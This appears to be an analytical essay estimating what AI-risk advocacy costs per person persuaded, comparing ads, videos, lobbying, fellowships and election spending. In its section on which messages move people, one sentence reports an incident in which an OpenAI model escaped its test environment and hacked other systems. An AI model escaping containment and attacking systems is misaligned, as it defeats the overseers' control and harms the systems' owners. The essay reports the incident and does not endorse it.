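The open conversation moved people 21 times as far as the covert ones on a yes-or-no question, but about 11 times as far on the researchers' measure of attitudes (0.36 against 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary). On both measures, many weak exposures moved people much less than one strong one. But nobody in the experiment had only one covert conversation, so we can't tell whether the small effect grew over the eight weeks. The effect of an openly persuasive ad shown six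 times might accumulate better than that of a chatbot that can persuade only when its subject comes up.

Whether persuasion lasts also depends on what people hear from others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbot raised their belief substantially, but a later correction reversed the effect. Warnings about AI may be harder to undo, since a correction can't simply show that they are false. Still, the AI industry's own advertising will reach many of the same people, so an AI safety group's message may not be the last one they hear.

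News about AI could make an ad's effect last longer. Hill and colleagues argue that a steady flow of similar messages can hold opinion in place, and people who have seen an ad about losing control of AI may take the next alarming headline as confirmation. A single headline probably won't be enough, because the effects of news fade too. In one study Hill and colleagues cite, reports of American casualties in Iraq reduced support for the war, but that effect had a half-life of about 30 days.

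Alarming news would also reach the control group. If it convinced most of these people, who had never seen the ads, the campaign's measured effect would shrink toward zero even though everyone the campaign had persuaded still held the view. The donor would have paid to persuade those people some months before the news would have. That could be worth a lot if a legislature voted during those months, but very little if it voted afterwards.

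## Estimates made for AI risk messages

The prices so far come from ads about vaccines, candidates and immigration. Safety groups and their donors have also made estimates for messages about AI risk, but all except the Existential Risk Observatory's conversion rates count minutes of viewing, impressions, subscribers or clicks rather than changes of opinion. To get a cost per persuaded person from these, a donor has to estimate separately how many people the messages persuaded.

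### Minutes of viewing

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to do for AI safety videos what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, which is to publish a figure for what each dollar achieves. (Austin Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds such projects, and is not the Chen whose team calculated $100 per voter.) Their unit, which Abramovitch and Chen (2025) introduced in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

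QAVM = views × video length × share of the video watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three factors give the total minutes people spent watching. Abramovitch asked creators for this figure and, when they didn't supply it, assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three are judgments:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and most audiences should score between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
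- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video gets an important point across. The average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1. If you would trade four minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.25.
- Qm is how well the message agrees with the funder's aims, from −1 to 1. A funder who most wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video about pausing AI 0.5.

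Suppose a 12-minute video costs $20,000 and gets a million views, and people watch a third of it on average, for a total of 4 million minutes. If Qa is 4 and the other two weights are 0.5, the weights multiply to 1, and the video yields 200 QAVM per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels yield roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar. Paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. A 30-second Super Bowl ad in 2025 cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, which is 60 million viewer-minutes, or about 8 per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen multiplied this by 3 because the audience was mostly American, and got 24 QAVM per dollar. The estimates for these alternatives exclude the cost of making a video.

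A good channel therefore looks 6 to 12 times as cost-effective as the Super Bowl, but much of the difference can come from the weights. Abramovitch originally credited Miles with 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar, which is four times the Super Bowl's figure. Multiplying by an audience weight of 12 gives about 380 QAVM per dollar. In the comments, Abramovitch suggested income as a rough guide to audience quality, which would give the average American a weight of 7. With that weight instead of 3, the Super Bowl would score just over 50.

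### Objections to the measure

Several creators disputed the data. Miles replied that his total funding was about $300,000 and that his videos, including those for the channel Computerphile, had been watched for around 144 million minutes. Together these corrections would make his work up to 15 times as cost-effective as the post had estimated. Chen answered that the post's $1 million cost estimate was meant to include income Miles had given up to make videos. Even at that cost, the corrected viewing time would raise the unweighted figure from 32 to 144 minutes per dollar.

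Michaël Trazzi, who posts AI safety clips on TikTok, said the post had understated their viewing time about tenfold. With the correct minutes, the clips got 160 unweighted minutes per dollar instead of 18, even at the higher of two disputed costs. Such errors can be fixed, and Abramovitch and Chen invited corrections. But the ranking isn't yet a good guide to where to give money, because one creator's correction can change an estimate by a factor of ten.

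The weights are harder to determine. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's long YouTube interviews a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi used the same three factors and got 2.7. Trazzi had an interest in a high score, but also a good argument, since the podcast Cognitive Revolution had republished one of the interviews and had a weight about 12 times as high. Miles's high audience weight came partly from an informal poll of about 50 people, most of them at a venue and a social evening popular with San Francisco's AI community. Abramovitch acknowledged that bias and told readers to enter their own weights. A reader of the version on Manifund's site, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed using Anthropic's videos as the reference instead of Miles's, which would change every fidelity score.

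Most of this weighting is probably a mistake for a campaign aimed at voters. Abramovitch values Miles's audience because some of its members may become safety researchers, and one such viewer could easily be worth a thousand others. But in an opinion poll or a referendum, that viewer counts no more than anyone else.

Another dispute was over whether a viewer's later minutes are worth as much as the first. One reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the hour-long video yields more total minutes. Abramovitch tentatively agreed, but would prefer the long video if 5 to 6 million people watched it. That implies an hour is worth 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, whereas counting every minute equally would make it worth 30 times as much. Michael Dickens, another reader, suggested using the logarithm of minutes,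 which would make the hour worth about six times as much.

Drew Spartz, whose own channel did well in the ranking, offered ad prices as evidence for longer videos. Advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. If viewers spend 30 seconds on a clip and five or more minutes on a long video, the price gap is at least as large as the gap in viewing time. But advertisers care about sales, and a clip too short to sell a product might be long enough to tell someone that some scientists fear extinction.

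The most serious objection to QAVM is that it measures attention rather than changes in belief. One commenter compared it to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch replied to similar criticism that the real goals were things like career changes, protests and letters to governments, and that minutes were an imperfect proxy for them. They may be a poor proxy. Trazzi pointed to a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations that pressed viewers to email their representatives and produced about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations led to far fewer. Insistently asking viewers to send emails seems to matter more for getting emails sent than holding their attention.

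### From a view to a persuaded person

Views are more useful than QAVM for estimating a price per person, because the number of views can be multiplied by the chance that a view persuades someone. Dickens recalculated the ranking in views per dollar and got 217 for Trazzi's TikTok clips, 36 for AI in Context (a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours) and 7 for Miles. Suppose every view is a different person and one viewer in 100 is persuaded, an invented rate. The price per person persuaded would then be about 46 cents for TikTok, $2.80 for AI in Context and $14 for Miles.

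A short clip and a long film are unlikely to persuade the same share of viewers. If the film persuaded 5% and the clip 0.1%, AI in Context would cost 56 cents per person persuaded and TikTok $4.60. Nobody has measured either rate, so either could be cheaper.

Correcting for two other problems would raise all these prices. Many viewers of an established AI safety channel have watched it before and already agree with it, so Dickens suggested giving more credit for views above a channel's usual number. The list also includes only channels that survived long enough for someone to evaluate them. AI in Context had made only one substantial video, a hit, and a member of its team said to expect the next one to do worse. A donor paying for a new channel should expect less than 150 QAVM per dollar.

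### ControlAI's advertising plan

ControlAI would spend $16 million of its proposed $50 million annual budget on ad space. Miotti and colleagues use a YouTube CPM of about $9, with a range from $3 to $23 depending on the ad and campaign. At $9, the $16 million buys 1.8 billion impressions, and across the range it buys between 700 million and 5.3 billion. They expect about 2 billion impressions in the United States, ten times what ControlAI gets now.

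That total doesn't match their budget. They assume in a footnote that only 60% of the ad spending, or $9.6 million, goes to the United States. At their average CPM of $9, this buys about 1.1 billion impressions. Getting 2 billion would require a CPM of $4.80, which is within their range but well below that average. Some of the gap might be filled by views they don't pay for, since their current figure of 200 million includes unpaid views, but the plan describes the 2 billion as ad impressions.

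The same problem affects a figure they present as a minimum, that every American adult would see the ads about three times if they were spread evenly. That would take 800 million impressions, and the US share of the budget buys that many only if the CPM is $12 or less. At $23, it buys about 420 million, or between one and two per adult.

Miotti and colleagues think three showings would be too few, because the average person needs to see each key message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. This is a marketing rule of thumb with some academic support. They therefore consider concentrating the ads on 10% of adults, who would see them about 30 times each, or on 5%, who would see them about 60 times. They expect further showings to keep having some effect even after dozens, because the message is new and complicated, but say that no academic research backs this. The rule of thumb is about remembering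 a message, which people can do without believing it.

ControlAI also wants to increase its email subscribers from 180,000 to 2 million within a year. When it asks subscribers to contact their lawmakers, about 2% do so. Subscribers have already shown much more interest than people who see an ad, so the 2% isn't a response rate for the ads. At that rate, one email to 2 million subscribers would lead 40,000 people to act. Miotti and colleagues think the rate won't fall tenfold as the list grows, so their worst case is a little over 4,000 people.

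If the whole $16 million went into recruiting the 1.8 million extra subscribers, each would cost about $9. Each person who acted on the first email would cost about $440, though later emails would bring further actions at almost no extra cost. About 30,000 ControlAI supporters have sent more than 200,000 messages between them. Some of the new subscribers would have agreed with ControlAI before seeing an ad, so $9 is the cost of finding a supporter, whether or not the ad persuaded them.

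In the plan, Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI has about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million. They say they produced these probabilities "mostly by gut feeling". They list six barriers, including keeping a good internal culture while growing fast, making AI a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries, and getting a ban that either includes China or can deter it. A 10% chance of overcoming all six implies an average chance of about 68% at each, given that the earlier ones had been overcome. If the chance at each were 50%, the chance of overcoming all six would be 1.6%. The 10% and 30% estimates don't come from evidence about advertising, so a donor can't use them to work out what a persuaded person is worth.

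In a footnote to the plan, Miotti and colleagues expect that spending 30 times as much on ads would buy only 10 to 15 times as many impressions, or 4 times as many in the worst case. A CPM of $9 would then rise to an average of $18 to $27, or nearly $70 in the worst case. They add that at this scale there are probably no more people whom ads alone could mobilize. Both effects could raise the cost per persuaded person.

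### Clicks and self-rated changes of mind

The AI Safety and Governance Fund (AISGF) reports some of the lowest costs in the field. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a page by AISGF and its partner AIGSI, describes long text ads on Reddit that cost as little as 10 cents per click and always under 50 cents. About 5% of people who see the ads click on them, compared with a Reddit benchmark of 0.2% to 0.6%. Three-quarters of the votes on the ads are upvotes, while most ads on the site get more downvotes than upvotes.

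These are impressive results for advertising, and they probably mean that the ads are well written and that AISGF chose its audiences well. But clicks don't measure how many people changed their minds. People click because they're curious, because they want to argue, or because they already worry about AI. An ad can also persuade someone who reads it and never clicks.

At 10 cents per click and a 5% click rate, AISGF pays half a cent per impression, which is a CPM of $5. Suppose only people who click can be persuaded. If a net one in ten of them changes their mind, the cost is $1 per person persuaded. If it is one in 100, the cost is $10, or $50 at 50 cents per click. If everyone who clicks already agreed, the ads persuade no one. Any of these outcomes is possible at the same click price. Choosing ads by their click rate could make persuasion more expensive, since the people most likely to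 click on a post about AI killing everyone may already believe it will.

AISGF has also built a chatbot that argues that AI might kill everyone. After an exchange, it asks users "How helpful was this?" on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The average rating is nearly 5. Because the question is about helpfulness, someone who found the answer clear but was no more worried than before might reasonably choose 5 or 6. One user who chose 0 said they were already convinced.

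The ratings also come only from people who clicked, started a conversation and rated it. Most people who saw an ad did none of these things. To estimate the cost of persuading one person, AISGF would also need a control group and a follow-up survey some weeks later.

### A worked estimate

A donor can calculate the cost of an AI risk campaign from ControlAI's advertising prices and the effects found in earlier experiments. All the inputs below are disputable, but readers can replace any they disagree with.

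At a $9 CPM, one impression costs 0.9 cents. Showing the ad to someone seven times, the lower end of ControlAI's rule of thumb, costs 6.3 cents. (A single Super Bowl spot costs almost the same, at 6.7 cents per viewer.)

The next input is the effect of all seven showings together. The immigration video in the chatbot study still moved opinion by 5 points after five weeks. If 1% of that survived in the field, as the researchers assumed, the effect would be 0.05 points, and if 14% survived, as their median expert guessed, it would be 0.7 points. The price per persuaded person is then

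$0.063 / 0.0005 = $126, or $0.063 / 0.007 = $9

Both effects already include five weeks of fading, so they need adjusting only for fading after that. Adjusting them for the 38% that remained at five weeks would count the same fading twice. On the power curve fitted to the chatbot follow-up, about half of the effect present at five weeks remains at six months, so the cost of persuading one person roughly doubles.

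The vaccine ads give a third estimate, which doesn't depend on a guess about the field discount. Their average effect, measured within two days, was 0.55 points, which implies an immediate cost of about $11 per person persuaded. This figure still has to be adjusted for all of the fading.

| Basis for the effect | Price at first measurement | Price at five weeks | Price at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
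| Survey effect, 1% remains in the field | $126 (five weeks) | $126 | about $260 |
| Vaccine ads | $11 (two days) | about $30 | about $64 |
| Survey effect, 14% remains in the field | $9 (five weeks) | $9 | about $19 |

The vaccine row seems the most reasonable starting point because it is based on ads shown in real feeds. Its later prices are probably too low, because the retention figures come from conversations and a three-minute video, whereas the effects of televised ads have vanished within days. If the effect decayed exponentially, the $9 in the bottom row would rise to about $500 at six months, and the $126 to about $7,000.

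The cost also depends heavily on the number of showings. The survey effects came from watching a video once. If the other six showings add nothing, a campaign that stopped after one would pay $18 instead of $126, or $1.29 instead of $9. If ControlAI is right that people need to see a message seven times, stopping after one would achieve almost nothing. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to one, three or seven showings.

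The cost of persuading one person is proportional to the CPM. At a CPM of $3, the two five-week prices from the survey are $42 and $3, and at $23 they are $322 and $23. Staff would add 4% to 8% to the $16 million, because ControlAI would put about six people on advertising at $100,000 to $200,000 each.

For a campaign of $8 million, these differences mean the following:

| Price per person | People persuaded |
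|---|---|
| $126 (worked estimate, high) | about 63,000 |
| $100 (published estimate for ordinary campaign ads) | 80,000 |
| $30 (vaccine effect after five weeks) | about 270,000 |
| $9 (worked estimate, low) | about 890,000 |
| $3.41 (vaccine ads, worldwide) | about 2.3 million |

The figures in the bottom row are very unlikely for an American campaign, because the vaccine ads often ran in countries where advertising is cheap. The five states where the Future of Life Institute advertised have about 30 million residents, so 2.3 million people would be one resident in 13.

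ControlAI's $9.6 million for the United States would be enough to show about 152 million people an ad seven times each. That would persuade about 76,000 of them at the high estimate of the price per person persuaded, and just over a million, or 0.4% of American adults, at the low estimate. Many more would probably remember the message, since ads are better at spreading information than at changing opinions. If lack of awareness is the main obstacle, as Miotti and colleagues believe, the plan could work even if the price per person persuaded is high. But awareness of extinction risk would still have to lead people to demand action, and tests of AI messages give some reason to doubt that it does.

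### Which messages move people

A warning that AI could cause human extinction may have different effects on what people think and what they do.

In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about the harms AI causes today. Critics had feared that talk of extinction would distract the public from problems such as bias and misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider research, cites the result as evidence against such distraction in individuals, but notes that extinction warnings could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

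For a donor, this is the best evidence that an extinction message can persuade at all, because the experiments had a comparison group, unlike most of the surveys safety groups have run. The results from the Harvard audience also suggest that such a message can persuade. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident in them, which would be odd if they had only been humouring the speaker. However, the event lasted an hour, so its results are a poor guide to how well an ad would work.

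Messages about extinction did poorly in a randomized trial of willingness to act, which the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms already happening.

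The extinction text's score of 14 is on an index that sets the top message, the environmental one, at 100. The index shows the order of the messages and gives some idea of the gaps between them. The score doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or that the extinction text was one-seventh as persuasive as the environmental one, so it can't be used in the price formula. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a much better measure than stated willingness, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how many signatures any of the texts produced.

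*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the American comparison of 18 short messages, found a similar order, with jobs and children at the top. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

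Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, which described AI as a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often. A new message about extinction might do far better than the three in this test. But extinction also came near the bottom in the British trial, which used different texts and a different method, so bad writing probably doesn't fully explain its low score.

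Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three other reasons. People push away reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All three effects are well known in other contexts, but the researchers say they have no direct evidence that these explain reactions to AI. Their focus groups also raised a difficulty for the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

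Concrete messages also seem to help people promoting AI. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy's report on winning public support for AI, included a randomized test on 2,004 British adults. A modest promise of shorter waits and better service in the National Health Service persuaded people more than dramatic visions of AI transforming society. An AI safety group that switches from extinction to everyday harms will therefore compete with an industry that can promise benefits of the same kind.

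Whether to make that switch depends on what the donor wants people to believe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about jobs or chatbots' effects on children could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that this anger might lead only to age limits for chatbots. Miotti and colleagues think a vague dislike of AI is not enough and can do harm, because governments would have to give up so much to ban superintelligence that they will settle for half-measures unless people understand that their survival is at stake.

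Nobody has measured the cost per person persuaded for an ad about jobs or an ad about extinction, but suppose they are $10 and $30. The jobs ad is then the better buy if the donor values a person it persuades more than a third as much as a person persuaded by the extinction ad. That is easy to believe of a group seeking general rules on AI. ControlAI counts it as a failure when its staff spend time on job losses, so the jobs ad might not be worth buying for ControlAI at any price.

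A campaign may not have to choose between talking about present problems and talking about catastrophe. In July and August 2026, Engagious had conservative and liberal focus groups react moment by moment to messages about AI. The story that worked with both began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and finally to catastrophe. Focus groups can't show how many people a message persuades, and a three-stage story may not fit into a 30-second ad. But a campaign could test the story against a message that starts with extinction, using a control group and a real petition.

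## Comparison with research grants, lobbying and fellowships

If persuading one person costs $100, then $100,000 could persuade 1,000 people or pay a researcher for about a year. To choose between these, a donor has to estimate how much persuading one person is worth, which for most campaigns depends on whether politicians do what the public wants.

### Whether laws follow public opinion

For two decades, the best-known research on whether American policy follows public opinion was by the political scientist Martin Gilens. He gathered polls on 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked which became law within four years. He concluded that when richer and poorer Americans disagreed, policy had almost nothing to do with what the poor or the middle class wanted. If that were true, persuading an ordinary citizen would be worth close to nothing.

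Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that the result came from how Gilens selected the data. Gilens looked only at policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This mixes policies the rich liked more with policies they liked less. Support can predict adoption within each set but seem unrelated to it when the two are combined (Simpson's paradox). When Enns analysed the public as a whole, policy changes did reflect what people wanted, even after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups. This correlation doesn't show that a point of support bought with advertising would help a bill pass, but it removes a major reason to think the effect is zero.

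The size and duration of a change in opinion also seem to matter. Page and Shapiro compared American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 and found that policy followed opinion most closely after large, stable changes on salient issues. Advertising typically changes opinion by less than a point, and the change mostly fades within weeks. Raising national support by ten points would require persuading about 26 million adults. At $30 each, the price implied by the vaccine ads after five weeks, that would cost $780 million, and the campaign would have to keep paying as people changed back.

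*Democracy's Denominator* found little or no relationship between public opinion and policy across hundreds of issues on the US national agenda from 1947 to 2000. The study drew its issues from a list of what the government was dealing with, whereas most earlier research drew them from survey questions. Pollsters tend to ask about issues people already care about, which could explain why earlier researchers found policy more responsive to opinion. Pollsters now ask about AI constantly, so it probably resembles the issues on which policy is more responsive, but that could change if public attention moves elsewhere.

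The Future of Life Institute aims its ads at state legislators. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) tested how closely state legislators follow their voters by comparing 4,192 votes in ten state legislatures with referendums on the same 33 laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. When a legislator's own ideology conflicted with the view of the district's voters, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive districts were no more likely to follow their voters than those in safe ones.

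These laws were controversial enough for citizens to force a referendum, so legislators may follow opinion more closely on ordinary bills. AI is also less tied to ideology than same-sex marriage or union rights, two of the subjects in the study. *Newsweek* scored members of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' scores were mostly mixed, except on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). If the parties divide this way on the rest of AI policy, persuading a legislator's constituents will be worth less.

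Matsusaka's findings suggest that, instead of changing voters' minds, a campaign could try to change who gets elected or tell legislators what their voters already think. Legislators sometimes misjudge their voters' opinions, and Matsusaka cites research in which they changed their votes after seeing evidence of constituents' views. A poll of 1,000 people costs $2,500 at the price per participant that Hewitt and colleagues assumed. A representative poll of one district would cost more, but still far less than moving that district's opinion by a point.

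### Persuading a public that already agrees

Most Americans already want AI regulated. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and 12% wanted less. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. If support from two-thirds of the public isn't enough to pass a law, raising it to 67% probably won't help much.

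These supporters rarely vote on the issue. After the November midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI was at the bottom of the list of what drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). An ad that adds one more supporter to this majority probably puts no new pressure on a legislator.

The salience of AI is rising, though. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. (Inflation was at 61%.) This is a much easier test than Buchanan's, because people could pick five issues. Advertising is unlikely to explain much of the increase. The ten-point rise from August to October represents about 26 million adults, and persuading that many people would have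 cost nearly $90 million even at $3.41 each, the vaccine ads' worldwide price. News and AI's growing presence in people's lives probably caused most of the increase.

But wanting "more regulation" commits people to very little. In a Politico poll reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. A group that wants safety testing may therefore have nearly all the public support it needs, while a group that wants a halt still has to persuade about half the country. A halt is also harder to argue for, because someone can agree that AI is dangerous and still want their own country to build it first.

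A widely held opinion can win a ballot measure even if few voters consider the issue important. On the same day that AI barely influenced votes for candidates, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A weak preference counts as much as a strong one on a ballot measure, whereas a legislator can ignore a view that voters hold weakly. Advertising may therefore be most valuable in a close ballot measure. Suppose a million people will vote and 49% favour the measure. A campaign needs to persuade just over 10,000 more, which would cost about $300,000 at $30 each. If 60% already favour it, the same ads would not change the result, though they might protect the lead against the other side's advertising.

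Public pressure has also helped to pass national laws. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, got around 200,000 people to write to British members of parliament about climate change. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. But the campaign organized people to demand a specific law. If an ad only makes people more favourable to regulation, someone still has to organize them to demand it.

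### The price of a lobbyist's results

The best-documented lobbying on extinction risk is ControlAI's work in Britain. lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns, including the Big Ask. ControlAI had no existing contacts when it began approaching politicians in December 2024. Its advisers briefed them one at a time and asked each to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in devolved legislatures.

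About three advisers did this work over 16 months, so they gained roughly 31 signatures per adviser-year. Around half of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters later signed.

Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They declare this conflict of interest and invite criticism. Their recommendation to give ControlAI more money deserves more caution than the count of signatures.

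The cost of the work was not reported, but ControlAI's funding plan allows $100,000 to $200,000 a year for each person working on advertising. If the British advisers cost the same, each signature cost $3,200 to $6,400 in advisers' time. The advisers also depended on the rest of the organization, which had 9 to 15 employees over the period. Counting all employees at the same rate, a signature cost $9,600 to $32,000, with a midpoint of about $20,000. This estimate may be too high because it includes employees who worked on public campaigns or other countries, but it also leaves out all costs other than staff.

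A low cost per signature doesn't guarantee a law. The Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on parliament for three and a half years and got 412 signatures from MPs, or 6 to 12 per person per year. That is well below ControlAI's 31, yet the Big Ask got its law. Zero Hour, a smaller climate campaign, has won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, with one or two people on parliamentary work. Its rate of 22 to 45 per person per year is about the same as ControlAI's, but its bill still isn't law. ControlAI had a less familiar issue to explain, and Zero Hour had the help of 75,000 registered supporters.

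ControlAI has achieved somewhat more than signatures. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza and their co-author were writing.

Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The evaluators note that these figures aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI mainly approached ordinary members of parliament, who don't have to disclose their meetings. But ministers write most British legislation, so the industry was meeting people with more power over the result.

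American legislators seem harder to reach than British ones. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries by March 2026. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress in about nine months. That is 20 per staff-year, compared with at least 40 meetings per staff-year in Britain. The American employees also met staff at more than 90 congressional offices, which may matter as much, because staff advise members how to vote.

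### The price of a fellow and a researcher

Fellowships train people for a career in AI safety. MATS, one of the best known, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In the comments on Scott Alexander's post *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, someone who appears to work for MATS put the cost of one additional place at $20,000 to $25,000. The comment dates from the programme's sixth cohort, so the cost may have risen since.

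A place in the programme costs $20,000 to $25,000, but not everyone who takes one becomes a researcher, and some would have become one without it. Suppose half the participants go on to safety research, and half of those would have done so anyway. Both fractions are invented, but they would put the cost of each additional researcher at $80,000 to $100,000, four times the price of a place. Excluding people who would have become researchers anyway is the same correction that a control group makes for advertising. It matters just as much for fellowships, because they choose the applicants who are most likely to succeed without help.

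Another commenter pointed out that most participants had already spent dozens to hundreds of hours on AI safety before applying, often with help from separately funded groups, so the price of a place covers only the last step in producing a researcher.

Research grants are harder to price. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. The average is about $37,000, but a grant may cover a few months of one person's work or part of a larger project, so the average doesn't show what a year of research costs. A reasonable guess for a year of an independent researcher's work is about $100,000, which matches the low end of what ControlAI expects to pay its staff. Researchers at organizations that compete with AI companies for talent can cost several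 times as much.

### The price of a seat

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October on candidates in the 2026 midterms who favour AI regulation.

The industry had raised far more. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, had brought in over $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Meta had put $45 million into one super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates) and then $65 million into two more. But Rouhandeh puts the pro-AI groups' direct spending on candidates at just over $29 million by late October. If the counts are comparable, safety donors outspent the industry on candidates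 by about five to three. Rouhandeh's figure leaves out nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, so the industry's total was probably higher.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, an average of about $1.2 million per seat. That is the cost of taking part in a race, and changing the winner must cost much more. If the money changed one result in 20, for example, each changed seat cost about $23 million.

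In the most expensive race, a large sum achieved little. In June, the safety network Public First spent about $15 million to help Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so even a win for Bores would only have elected a stronger supporter of the cause. The industry also lost a race in November, after two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina.

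Election spending might still influence politicians who aren't in the race. Curi quotes Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and began donating because politicians would otherwise be afraid to criticize an industry with so much money. If $15 million convinced a hundred other candidates that someone would defend them, it may have been well spent even though Bores lost. Nobody has measured that effect. Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections in June and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money, which might also be true of their opponents.

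Donors can also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 by the end of March. Federal law limits how much each person can give a candidate, so many moderately rich donors can give more this way than one very rich donor can.

### Converting the results into one unit

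There is no natural way to compare the value of signatures, fellows, researcher-years and seats. Even Abramovitch and Chen's quality-adjusted viewer-minutes can only rank videos against each other. Donors have tried to compare these outcomes by asking insiders how much of one they would trade for another, by guessing how much each dollar reduces the risk, and by calculating how much a persuaded person would have to be worth to justify the spending.

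Alexander's survey is the main attempt to ask insiders how they value different outputs. Readers of his blog with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmaking, compared various outputs with one more technical alignment researcher from a programme like MATS. Alexander kept 50 of the 61 responses, and most of the people he excluded had failed a comprehension check. One of the outputs was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values, so the answers could be converted into dollars per researcher. The median was $125,000, although individual answers varied widely.

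The other medians imply that a typical AI journalist was worth 1.2 researchers, a typical policy worker about 0.7, and a "good video explainer" about two, or $250,000. The respondents therefore saw value in communicating with the public. But they put a value on explainers and journalists, not on each person persuaded, and nobody knows how many people they imagined a good explainer would reach.

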